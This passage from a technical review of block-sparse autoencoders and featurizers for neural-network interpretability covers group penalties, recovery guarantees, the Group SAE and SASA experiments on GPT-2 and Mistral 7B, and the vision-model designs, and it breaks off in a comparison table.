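For any given length of $u$, the error is smallest when $u$ points the same way as $v$. That leaves only the length $r$ to choose, and minimising $\frac{1}{2}(\lVert v \rVert_2 - r)^2 + \theta r$ gives $r = \lVert v \rVert_2 - \theta$, or zero if this is negative. The result is the *block soft-threshold*:

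$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(v) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert v \rVert_2},\, 0\right) v$$

A group threshold of 1 shrinks the code (3, 4) from length 5 to length 4, giving (2.4, 3.2), which has the same direction. A coordinate-wise threshold of 1 subtracts 1 from each coefficient, giving (2, 3), which turns the vector by about 3 degrees. On a ring of months, the angle identifies the month, so turning the vector changes the content of the feature, while shrinking it changes only the strength.

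| Coefficients | Atoms share a block | Atoms are separate |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, 3) |
| (0.5, 4) | (0.38, 3.01) | (0, 3) |
| (0.8, 0.9) | (0.14, 0.15) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, the block rule keeps a small coordinate that the coordinate-wise rule sets to zero. In the third row, two weak coefficients together pass a threshold that neither passes alone.

*Block TopK* avoids shrinkage by keeping the $k$ blocks with the largest Euclidean norms unchanged and setting the others to zero. For three blocks with coefficients (3, 4), (4.5, 0) and (2, 2), block TopK with $k = 1$ keeps (3, 4). An ordinary TopK with two active atoms would keep the 4 and the 4.5, which belong to different blocks.

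The L2,1 norm also removes the incentive for splitting that Dalili and Mahdavi identified in the L1 penalty. If the atoms in each block are perpendicular and have unit length, a block's coefficient vector is as long as the vector it contributes to the reconstruction. By the triangle inequality, any combination of blocks that produces a vector of length $r$ then has a penalty of at least $r$. A single block achieves this minimum for every direction in its subspace, so adding an atom inside the subspace does not lower the penalty. For the activation at 45 degrees in the earlier example, the block's loss is 0.095, the same as for a dedicated atom. But the penalty does not discourage splitting either. Two blocks that span the same plane could each represent half of the ring without increasing the penalty, and the only drawback would be one fewer block for other features.

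### The most probable code

Fel and colleagues derive the count of active blocks from a probabilistic model of activations. In their model, an activation is a sum of block contributions plus Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension:

$$x = \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g z_g + \varepsilon$$

The dictionary is fixed and the atoms in each block are orthonormal. Each block independently follows a *spike-and-slab* prior. Its coefficients are all zero with probability $1 - q$ (the spike) and uniformly distributed over a $b$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$ with probability $q$ (the slab).

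The aim is to find the code with the highest posterior probability given $x$, known as the maximum a posteriori code. By Bayes' rule, its logarithm is the sum of the log-likelihood, the log-prior and a constant. Gaussian noise gives the log-likelihood

$$\log p(x \mid z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \text{const}$$

In the log-prior, each inactive block contributes $\log(1-q)$ and each active block contributes $\log(q/V)$. Switching on one block therefore changes the total by $\log(q/V) - \log(1-q)$, wherever in the ball its coefficients lie:

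$$\log p(z) = G\log(1-q) - \lVert z \rVert_{2,0}\,\log\frac{(1-q)V}{q}$$

Adding the two expressions, reversing the sign and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\frac{(1-q)V}{q}$$

over codes whose blocks all lie inside the ball. A block is worth activating only if it lowers half the squared error by more than $\lambda$. For $\sigma = 1$, $q = 0.05$ and $R = 10$, $\lambda$ is about 5.9 for one-dimensional blocks, 8.7 for two dimensions and 11.3 for three. Larger blocks therefore have to explain more before they switch on.

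The exact size of $\lambda$ is less meaningful than the form of the penalty. The prior has a probability at zero but a density elsewhere, and comparing the two makes $V$ depend on the units of the coefficients. Changing the slab also changes the penalty. Fel and colleagues note that a Gaussian slab adds a squared-length term for active blocks, and that a density falling exponentially with block length leads to the L2,1 norm. If the spike remains, the objective also keeps the count of active blocks.

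The model's assumptions are more restrictive. It requires each concept manifold to span a low-dimensional linear subspace, which a curve winding through many dimensions does not. The slab fills the whole ball, so the prior doesn't encode that the months lie on a ring. The model also assumes that blocks switch on independently, which is false for "dog" and "animal". Fel and colleagues treat the model as a hypothesis and suspect that block sparsity would not suit language or video if applied directly.

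Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 active blocks from 1,000. Practical methods replace the count of active blocks with the L2,1 norm, choose blocks greedily, or keep the $k$ longest blocks. The three featurizers that Fel and colleagues tested on vision models either use the L2,1 norm or keep the $k$ longest blocks.

### No preferred basis inside a block

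The same subspace has many orthonormal bases. If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, then

$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g), \qquad \lVert Q z_g \rVert_2 = \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

so changing the atoms and coefficients together alters neither the reconstruction nor the block's length. The L2,1 norm, the count, the block soft-threshold and block TopK depend on a block only through its length, and they treat all these bases alike. The L1 norm does not. For the code (3, 4) it is 7, but it falls to 5 after a rotation that points one atom straight at the activation. The converse also holds. Rotations and reflections can carry any coefficient vector to any other of the same length, so a penalty on a block that ignores the choice of basis can depend only on length.

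A single atom in a block has no fixed meaning. Two training runs might find the same plane with bases 45 degrees apart, and the cosine similarity between matched atoms would then be 0.71 even though the subspaces are identical. Fel and colleagues interpret a block by applying principal component analysis to its contributions, which orders the directions by how much the concept varies along them.

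The invariance holds only for orthonormal bases. If two unit atoms in a block have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have equal length but contribute vectors of length 1.95 and 0.45, so the penalty no longer matches the size of the contribution.

A ReLU breaks the invariance because it makes the coefficients non-negative, which confines a block's contributions to a cone between its atoms. With $b$ perpendicular atoms, the cone covers a fraction $1/2^b$ of all directions, or an eighth for three atoms, and rotating the atoms changes which directions it covers. An extra atom can restore the missing directions, as with the three atoms 120 degrees apart on the circle, but the penalty would again favor some directions over others. In that example, a unit vector along one atom has the code (1, 0, 0), of length 1, while a unit vector midway between two atoms has the code (1,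 1, 0), of length 1.41.

### When a known dictionary reveals the right blocks

Signal processing offers guarantees for a simpler problem, in which the dictionary is already known and there is no noise. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, measure how much blocks overlap by the *block-coherence*

$$\mu_B = \max_{g \neq h} \frac{1}{b}\,\rho(D_g^\top D_h)$$

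where $\rho$ is the largest singular value. The *sub-coherence* $\nu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms in the same block. They prove that a code with $k$ active blocks is recoverable if

$$kb < \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu_B} + b - (b-1)\frac{\nu}{\mu_B}\right)$$

Under this condition, two methods find the true code. One chooses the code with the smallest L2,1 norm among those that reproduce the signal exactly. The other, a greedy method, picks the block that responds most strongly to the unexplained part of the signal at each step, then refits all the blocks chosen so far.

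With orthonormal blocks, $\nu = 0$. Write $c = b\mu_B$ for the largest cosine between a direction in one block and a direction in another. The condition becomes

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

This inequality follows from how the greedy method picks blocks. Let the longest active block have length 1. The other $k-1$ active blocks can reduce its response by at most $(k-1)c$, while an inactive block's response is at most $kc$. The method therefore picks an active block whenever $1 - (k-1)c > kc$, which is the same inequality. If $c = 0.1$, it holds for up to five active blocks.

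For single atoms, the corresponding guarantee is $kb < \frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. The value of $c$ lies between $\mu$ and $b\mu$. When $c = \mu$, the block guarantee covers $b$ times as many active atoms, but this gain nearly disappears when $c = b\mu$. The benefit of the block rule therefore depends on how the subspaces are arranged.

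Neither guarantee covers the sparsity levels common in interpretability. For 32,768 atoms in 768 dimensions, grouped into orthonormal blocks of four, $c$ is at least 0.071 under any arrangement, because so many subspaces must overlap. The block guarantee therefore covers at most 7 active blocks, or 28 atoms, compared with at most 14 atoms for a flat dictionary of the same size. Some of Fel and colleagues' dictionaries use 64 active blocks.

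Recovery often works even when this sufficient condition does not hold. Eldar and colleagues simulated recovery with random dictionaries, including one of 400 atoms in 40 dimensions with blocks of four, and the greedy block method succeeded far more often than the version that ignores blocks. For noisy signals and codes that are only approximately block-sparse, *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) proves that recovery by minimising the L2,1 norm is stable if the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently block-sparse code.

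### Learning the dictionary

An interpretability researcher has to learn the blocks as well as select them. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021) studies a one-layer autoencoder that uses the same matrix $A$ to encode and decode. The autoencoder computes $z_g = \mathrm{sh}_\lambda(A_g^\top x)$ for each block and reconstructs $\hat{x} = Az$. The paper calls the block soft-threshold $\mathrm{sh}_\lambda$ a "Group ReLU".

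The theorem assumes that the data come without noise from a true dictionary $A^*$ with the same block structure. At most $\gamma$ blocks are active, every block is equally likely to be active, and coefficients from different blocks are uncorrelated. Active blocks have lengths between $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$. The learned blocks are orthonormal, and each starts within $\delta$ of its true counterpart. The analysis uses the average gradient over unlimited data.

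Under these conditions, a single encoder pass can identify the active blocks. A true block responds with at least $B_{\min}(1-\delta)$ minus interference, and an inactive one responds only to interference, which is at most $\gamma B_{\max}(c + \delta)$. (The paper has $\mu_B$ in place of $c$, which omits a factor of $b$ under its own definition.) The support is correct for any threshold in the range

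$$\gamma B_{\max}(c+\delta) \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; B_{\min}(1-\delta) - \gamma B_{\max}(c+\delta)$$

if the range is not empty. The second part of the proof shows that each gradient step multiplies the squared distance to the true block by a factor below 1 and adds a small constant. The weights therefore approach a neighbourhood of the true dictionary without necessarily reaching it.

The starting condition is strict. With three active blocks of two atoms and lengths between 4 and 5, as in the paper's simulation, $\delta$ can be at most 0.12 even if the true blocks do not overlap, which means the atoms would have to start about 5 degrees from their true directions on average. In the simulation they started about 80 degrees away, and training still moved them toward the true dictionary. The group-sparse autoencoder ended closer to it than a flat one did, and only the group-sparse one recovered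 the correct supports. But the dictionary had 1,000 atoms in 950 dimensions, so superposition was slight, and the network started from a perturbed copy of the true dictionary with the correct blocks already in place.

### One encoder pass instead of a search

An encoder that applies the block soft-threshold once performs only the first step of an iterative search for the best code, so it can activate the wrong blocks. Suppose an activation of length 5 consists only of block 1 with coefficients (3, 4), and block 2 contains a direction whose cosine with this activation is 0.3. Block 2's response has length 1.5, so it passes a threshold of 1 and stays on with length 0.5. An exact search would keep block 2 off, because subtracting block 1's contribution leaves a remainder of length 1, and block 2's response to that remainder is only 0.3.

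A separately trained encoder can cancel some of this interference, but a linear map cannot cancel all of it when there are more atoms than dimensions. In Fel and colleagues' synthetic test, the block methods used a single pass and did only slightly worse than a least-squares fit given the true active subspaces, which recovered 99% of the variance. However, the data had no noise, and only four of the 128 factors were active at a time. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings from a sweep. Settings cannot be chosen this way for a real network because its true factors are unknown.

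These results don't establish that training a dictionary from a random start on activations from a language or vision model will find the subspaces the network uses. The recovery theorems assume that the correct dictionary is known, the convergence theorem assumes that training starts close to it, and all assume that the data are block-sparse.

### Choices the formula leaves open

The researcher has to set the block size. Blocks that are too small divide a concept between them, and blocks that are too large have room for several concepts. They also respond more to noise: if each coordinate has noise of standard deviation 0.5, the typical length from noise alone is about 0.5 for one atom and 2 for sixteen. A dictionary with blocks of different sizes therefore needs different thresholds. The general penalty in Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for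 Structured Sparsity*, allows for this by giving each group its own weight $\eta_g$:

$$\Omega(z) = \sum_{g} \eta_g \lVert z_g \rVert$$

Another option is to start with generous blocks and discourage them from using every dimension, as Dalili and Mahdavi do with a rank penalty.

The assignment of atoms to blocks can be fixed or learned. Fel and colleagues fix it before training, for example by making atoms 1 to 3 the first block. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the atoms can move anywhere during training and their numbering has no meaning, but it does force every block to have the same size. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010) learns the assignment instead. The algorithm starts from a flat dictionary, merges the closest atoms into blocks up to a maximum size, then updates the atoms one block at a time, and repeats both steps. Unlike grouping the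 atoms of a finished SAE, this lets the blocks influence the atoms.

When blocks overlap, the penalty $\Omega$ no longer selects whole groups. With groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, switching off the first leaves only atom 3 active, so ensuring that the active atoms form a union of groups requires a different penalty.

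## Block autoencoders on language models

*Group SAEs*, an early attempt in 2024 to train block dictionaries on a language model, gave mostly negative results. They replace the L1 penalty of a standard SAE with the L2,1 norm over small blocks of latents, usually pairs. A later design, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi, beats flat SAEs on some tests of whether a concept stays within a single latent or block, but it reconstructs activations less accurately and gets lower AutoInterp scores.

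### Group SAEs on synthetic circles

The researchers began with synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They placed 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. Each circle consisted of the points $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$, where $a$ and $b$ were random unit vectors. (Two random vectors are not exactly perpendicular, so the circles were really ellipses.) Each circle was present with probability 1/100, so 16 were present on average, and an activation was the sum of one random point from each circle present.

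This is a hard test. Even if the 1,600 planes overlapped as little as possible, the result of Eldar and colleagues would guarantee recovery only when at most five circles are active and the dictionary is known.

Two ordinary SAEs, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, learned atoms that lay almost entirely in the planes of single circles, but they recovered only about half of the variance. The larger SAE had about twice as many atoms per circle as the smaller one. Four per circle, in two opposite pairs, would have been enough, so this is feature splitting.

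Each block of the first Group SAE also lay in the plane of a single circle, but its two atoms were copies of each other. Such copies lower the L2,1 norm. Suppose the coefficients along a direction must sum to 1. A single atom gives the block a norm of 1, while two identical atoms with coefficients of 0.5 give it a norm of $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.71$, so the penalty is 29% lower for the same reconstruction. The Group SAE did not require the atoms in a block to be orthonormal, which would have ruled out copies.

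The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty on positive inner products between atoms in the same block:

$$\sum_g \sum_{\substack{i,j \in g \\ i \neq j}} \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i^\top d_j)$$

where $d_i$ is atom $i$. The atoms then became perpendicular. The added term pushes them apart until they reach 90 degrees, and beyond that the L2,1 norm makes it expensive to represent the directions between them.

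They never solved the other problem, that several blocks shared each circle. Some sharing was unavoidable, because their target of four atoms per circle implies nonnegative coefficients, so a single pair of atoms cannot cover a circle. The L2,1 norm is lowest when four blocks share the circle, one for each quadrant.

### Weekdays and months in GPT-2

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the Group SAE had slightly higher explained variance and CE scores than a ReLU SAE of equal sparsity. The two latents in a block often fired on the same tokens and had related meanings. But the planes they spanned showed little interesting structure, and the researchers thought clustering the latents of an ordinary SAE might well have found the same pairs.

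They also checked the weekdays and months, which earlier work had found arranged in rings. For the months, they collected sentences that ended in a month name, chose the 25 latents that responded most, and reconstructed the activations from those latents alone. A ring appeared in the third and fourth principal components with both kinds of SAE. The ordinary latents mostly corresponded to single months, while many Group SAE latents fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the 25 Group SAE latents shared a block with another of the 25, far more than chance would produce.

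This suggests that some blocks were learning parts of the plane instead of single points. But both dictionaries needed many latents to span the weekday and month planes, so the penalty had not gathered either ring into one block. Versions with gated or TopK activations did not show the small gain in explained variance. The TopK version worked especially badly, and the researchers did not investigate it much further.

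### Attempts to learn the blocks

Fixed pairs suit only some features, since many may need just one latent, others need more than two, and some latents could reasonably belong to several blocks. A bad assignment is also hard to correct during training. When the atoms of a Group SAE trained on synthetic data were shuffled and training resumed, they did not return to the right blocks. The L2,1 norm is lower once related atoms share a block, but it does not push atoms in different blocks toward the same one. Fixing the blocks in advance is therefore safe only if related atoms end up together early in training.

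The researchers considered several ways to learn the assignment:

- Regroup the latents from time to time according to how often they fire together. This resembles the 2010 algorithm described earlier, but they never tried it.
- Treat any run of consecutively numbered active latents as a block. One of them tried this, apparently without much success.
- Give each latent a position in a low-dimensional "group space", in which latents that fire together attract each other and the rest repel.

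Before being applied to an SAE, the group space was tested on a simple table of points in two dimensions. Attraction stopped when two points were within 0.1 of each other, and repulsion stopped at a distance of 1. When only one true pair among the 100 items was present at a time, the pairs formed correctly. When each pair was present independently with probability 0.1, the true pairs still formed, but chance co-occurrences drew all the points into a circular arrangement. Many unrelated features occur together in text, so the harder second case would apply to a real SAE.

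The researchers came to doubt the whole approach. The true shape of few features is known, and a group of related latents could be either one multi-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional ones. They also showed that good reconstruction doesn't always require finding shared structure. For example, a dictionary with one latent per vocabulary token reconstructs a model's input embeddings perfectly with one active latent, although the embeddings probably contain more multi-dimensional structures than there are tokens.

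### How SASA processes an activation

SASA divides its latents into $K$ blocks of width $r$. The encoder multiplies an activation $h$, after layer normalisation, by a separate $r \times d$ matrix $E_k$ for each block:

$$p_k(h) = E_k h$$

There is no ReLU, so the coefficients can be negative. A gate then applies block TopK, which Dalili and Mahdavi call "Top-s". The $s$ longest blocks keep their coefficients as the code, $a_k = p_k$, and every other block has a code of zero. Finally, the decoder adds up the contributions of the selected blocks:

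$$\hat{h} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_k a_k$$

where the $r$ columns of $D_k$ are unit-length atoms.

The training objective adds a penalty to the squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*$$

The product $W_k = D_k E_k$ is the linear map that block $k$ applies when it is active. The *nuclear norm* $\lVert W_k \rVert_*$ is the sum of the map's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. Penalising this norm works like an L1 penalty on the singular values, so it can set them to zero in directions that a feature does not need. A block of width 6 could then represent a two-dimensional ring with a map of rank 2.

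Copying an atom brings no advantage, because replacing it with two identical ones, each with its encoder weights halved, leaves $W_k$ and its nuclear norm unchanged.

An auxiliary loss adapted from Gao and colleagues revives latents that have stopped firing by training them to reconstruct the remaining error. Fel and colleagues use a similar loss for whole blocks. They found that initializing the encoder as a suitably scaled transpose of the decoder prevented most dead blocks even without the loss.

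Dalili and Mahdavi tested the rank penalty on synthetic data with 128 features of one to eight dimensions and 128 blocks of width 10. They measured a block's effective rank as the number of leading singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values. The penalty brought the average rank of blocks closer to the dimension of their matched features. The average fell from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features, which is still well above one, and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional features. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%.

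### Why one block is cheaper than two

Unlike the L2,1 norm, the nuclear norm discourages SASA from splitting a feature across blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for a single feature whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d_i$-dimensional subspace. The proof requires that blocks have width $r \geq d_i$, that only one block may be active, and that the penalty satisfies $0 < \lambda_{\dim} < t^2/d_i$. Under these conditions, every global minimum of the expected objective sends almost all activations to one block, and the column space of that block's map is exactly the feature's subspace.

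The reason is that a block incurs its penalty once, however many activations it handles. For a circle with $t = 1$ and $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, the best map with one block multiplies every activation by 0.9, and the objective is 0.19. If one block instead handles the two arcs around the horizontal axis and another handles the two arcs around the vertical axis, each still needs a two-dimensional map to reconstruct its arcs well, and the best objective is about 0.33.

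The factor of 0.9 is a form of shrinkage, so the penalty reintroduces an error that TopK rules otherwise avoid. The penalty also disadvantages rare features, because a feature present in a small share of the data contributes little to the average error, but its block incurs the same kind of penalty as any other.

The theorem assumes a single feature and no noise, a much simpler setting than a language model, and it describes global minima that training may not reach. When several features are present, the encoder must also pick out the right blocks from their sum, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave that case open.

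Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic experiments go somewhat further. On a circle, a sphere and a helix with 5% noise, one block of width 4 responded across each whole shape, although the dictionary had 64 blocks. In the larger test described earlier, with four of 256 features active, each feature of up to 12 dimensions took one block of width 16, and each 16-dimensional feature took 1.2 blocks on average. They set the nuclear-norm penalty to zero in that test, so it cannot explain the result. But the dictionary had 256 blocks for 256 features, so splitting one feature would have left fewer blocks for the others. The Group SAE researchers wanted to prevent splitting in dictionaries with spare capacity.

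### How many activations a subspace needs

Collecting activations is expensive. On Mistral 7B, running the model on a million tokens takes about 25 times as long as training SASA on the results. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore ask whether blocks could learn from fewer tokens. For the same idealised feature in a $d$-dimensional activation space, they prove that principal component analysis estimates the feature's subspace to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

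$$n \geq 128 \left(\frac{d_i\, t}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

activations. They compare this with a flat dictionary of $N$ fixed atoms, in which each activation goes to the nearest atom. For every atom to receive at least one activation with the same probability, the sample must satisfy

$$n \geq (N-1)\log\left(\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}\right)$$

This is the coupon collector's problem, where the last few coupons take the longest to find. The covering bound implies that $N$ grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d_i-1}$ when the activations fill the feature's subspace. The flat dictionary's requirement therefore grows faster than the other bound for features of three or more dimensions, but more slowly for a circle.

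We can learn little about actual training from this comparison. The first formula gives a sufficient number of activations for a subspace, while the second gives a necessary number for a set of atoms. The first is also very loose, because without noise any $d_i$ linearly independent activations determine the subspace exactly. For example, the activations for two months that are not opposite each other would determine the plane of the ring. Neither formula accounts for having to discover which activations contain the feature.

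### The matched comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three flat SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 24,576 atoms. SASA grouped them into 4,096 blocks of width 6 and activated 20 blocks, or 120 coefficients, per token. The flat SAEs had a target of 120 active latents.

| Method | CE score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | AutoInterp |
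|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

The absorption figures are means over three seeds. SASA loses 1.3% of the model's next-token performance as measured by CE score, three to four times as much as the others.

The first-letter absorption test uses trained probes to identify the main latents for each letter, then measures how much of the letter's direction other latents supply when the main ones supply too little. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in four of the nine combinations of dictionary width and sparsity level, and its lead was largest in the setting shown in the table. With 60 active coefficients and the same 24,576 atoms, BatchTopK had lower absorption than SASA (9.1% versus 10.7%).

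SASA did better on *full* absorption, with the lowest score in eight of the nine cases. But full absorption requires every main latent to have an activation below $10^{-8}$. A signed coefficient in an active block is almost never that close to zero, so SASA can register full absorption only when all the blocks containing its main latents are off.

The Matryoshka SAE had the highest first-letter absorption in the table, which is surprising because the same design sharply reduced absorption in the Gemma-2-2B comparison described earlier. Part of the difference may come from the model or the training setup. In the GPT-2 comparison, SASA also had normalised inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, while the flat SAEs had neither.

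Family absorption extends the test to ten categories, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. SASA had the lowest mean in all nine settings, although the gap was small with 49,152 atoms and 240 active coefficients (58.1% against 58.6% for TopK). This test scores a whole block as one unit, and a block with six directions can account for more of a category than a single latent can.

Dalili and Mahdavi then asked whether the units that detect a category also identify its members, for instance whether a weekday block distinguishes Monday from Tuesday. They fitted a linear classifier to the coefficients of one block or of up to six flat latents. SASA reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best flat method. With four blocks or up to 24 latents, SASA reached 94.8% and BatchTopK 86.7%, so much of the information missing from the smaller set of flat latents was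 in additional ones.

The selection rule puts a flat dictionary with a separate latent for each weekday at a disadvantage, because a unit had to fire on at least half of the category's examples, and a latent for Monday alone normally would not. The result therefore shows that SASA's category detectors carry more information about members than the flat dictionary's do, but six freely chosen flat latents might still identify the weekday at least as accurately.

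AutoInterp also treated each block as one unit and measured its activity by the length of its contribution. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block combining several related values may be harder to describe in one explanation. For example, GPT-2 block 1473 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Those categories occupy separate regions of its six-dimensional space, so the block could represent one broad concept of time or several concepts that often occur together. Dalili and Mahdavi plot the block's months on a circle using a linear map fitted to put them there. With twelve points and six coordinates, such a map would explain about 55% of the variance in the target positions even for random points, so the plot is weak evidence that the months form a ring in the block's space.

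### Block width or fewer active units

At 24,576 atoms, mean first-letter absorption rose from 11.3% to 13.9% and family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4% when the block width was reduced from 6 to 2. Dalili and Mahdavi kept the number of active coefficients at 120, so the number of active blocks also rose from 20 to 60. Either change could have caused the increases in absorption.

Their wider set of runs with 12,288 atoms allows comparisons between dictionaries with the same number of active units, where a unit is a block or a flat latent. The table shows mean family absorption.

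| Active units | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA, by block width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46.8% | 37.3% | 26.5% | 29.2% (width 2), 36.0% (4), 50.5% (8) |
| 60 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 51.4% (width 2), 57.4% (4) |
| 120 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 78.9% (width 2) |

SASA has no consistent advantage here, and its wider blocks do worse than its narrower ones. Its low scores all come from runs with 20 or fewer active blocks, where family absorption was between 5% and 28%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using few units per token. Blocks make that practical, because 20 blocks of width 6 still supply 120 coefficients, while a flat SAE with 20 active latents would have only 20. (Whether to match units or coefficients is a question of cost.)

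Width also affects the other measures, and no single width was best on every measure. With 12,288 atoms and 120 active coefficients, the CE score fell from 99.0% at width 2 to 98.4% at width 8. First-letter absorption ranged from 12.3% to 15.1% with no clear trend. Accuracy at identifying category members, using up to 24 atoms, was 92.4% at width 2, 95.7% at widths 4 and 6, and 91.4% at width 8.

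### Steering Mistral 7B

A block might describe activations well without affecting the model's output. Dalili and Mahdavi tested for such an effect on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 4,096 blocks of width 8. They chose the block that best detected month names and the one that best detected weekdays. Each prompt gave a sentence and then repeated it up to the name, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation at the name and measured the total probability of month or weekday names as the next token.

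One experiment removed the part of the activation in the block's subspace. The controls were the second-best block for the same concept, the block for the other concept, and a random eight-dimensional subspace.

| Subspace removed | Probability of a month name | Probability of a weekday name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Second-best block | 85.9% | 88.1% |
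| Other concept's block | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part also made almost no difference. So the selected subspace affects the model's output, although nearly half of the probability remains without it.

In another experiment, they replaced the name in the prompt with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average contribution for months or weekdays. At twice its natural size, the added vector raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7% and of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1%. No control vector raised either above 12%. The month vector also raised month names to 56.8% in sentences written for weekdays, so it does more than boost words that the sentence already makes likely.

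These experiments don't show an advantage over flat dictionaries, because Dalili and Mahdavi did not run the same interventions with flat latents. The vector they added is also a single direction, which a flat atom could represent. Since they counted all month names together, the results don't show whether moving within the block changes one month into another.

The months seem less scattered in SASA than in the published Mistral SAE discussed earlier. Dalili and Mahdavi applied the selection rule that had picked out 77 flat latents in that SAE, and it picked out eight blocks in SASA. Two of these accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' activity on month names, and the months' average codes formed a complete ring in calendar order inside the dominant block. SASA also had lower first-letter absorption than the published SAE (25.9% against 66.1%) and a slightly higher CE score (95.1% against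 94.1%). But the published SAE used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, had twice as many atoms and activated 285 latents per token, compared with 80 coefficients in SASA, so these differences cannot be attributed to the blocks alone.

### Why the two designs had different outcomes

The clearest difference between Group SAEs and SASA is signed coefficients, which let a single block represent a full circle. Block width probably matters too. The months formed a ring in the third and fourth principal components of the Group SAE's reconstructions, so those activations varied in at least four dimensions, more than a pair can span. In a separate set of prompts about time, Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 components to explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations.

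The gate alone cannot explain SASA's better results, since the TopK version of the Group SAE was one of its worst. SASA combines its gate with signed codes, wider blocks, normalised inputs, an auxiliary loss and the nuclear norm. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi varied the block width but did not report any runs that removed the other parts one at a time. Of these parts, only the nuclear norm has been proven to favor a single block, and its effect on a language model is untested.

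The results also differ less than they first appear to. The main test of the Group SAE was whether a single block held a known ring, and the eight month blocks in Mistral don't meet that standard. The Group SAE had slightly better reconstruction than a ReLU SAE, while SASA had worse reconstruction than stronger TopK baselines. SASA seems to have fewer redundant blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi compared pairs of the 500 most active blocks in a GPT-2 dictionary with 12,288 atoms, using the largest cosine between their subspaces. The median was 0.131, and only 0.16% of pairs were above 0.5.

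*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* studies a block autoencoder in which the atoms of each block are orthonormal and the encoder is the decoder's transpose, so a block cannot contain copies of the same atom. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) places low-level latents under top-level ones. Dalili and Mahdavi found subspaces without training an autoencoder. They divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each. Combining up to 16 of these subspaces per activation explained 84.0% of the variance in new data, compared with 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional subspace.

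Recent work also questions whether the weekday ring is a suitable standard for judging any of these methods. Some activations may lie between two weekdays because the surrounding text shifted them there, not because they are intermediate positions on a ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) separates the two explanations using 49,678 text excerpts that end in a weekday. For each excerpt in the analysis, it replaces the final word with each of the seven weekdays and keeps the preceding text fixed, so that any shift due to the context affects all seven activations. If the weekdays are seven separate clusters that move with the context, a flat dictionary with one atom per day would not be splitting a continuous feature, and a block that spans their plane would mix the identity of the day with information about the context.

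## Block featurizers on vision models

Vision models are convenient for testing block dictionaries because many visual properties vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve or the brightness of a scene. Researchers can also render images in which only one of these properties changes. Fel and colleagues trained block dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers, on three models: InceptionV1, an image classifier; DINOv3, a general-purpose model trained on unlabeled images; and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text.

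### Three designs

All the designs use signed coefficients and sum the contributions $D_g z_g$ of the active blocks, but they compute the code differently. In this table, $v_g$ stands for the coefficients of block $g$ before selection.

| | Vanilla | Grassmannian | Group Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients $v_g$ | $E_g x + e_g$ | $\gamma D_g^\top x$ | $E_g x + e_g$ |
| Selection | Keep the $k$ longest blocks | Keep the $k$ longest blocks | Block soft-threshold $\theta_g$ |
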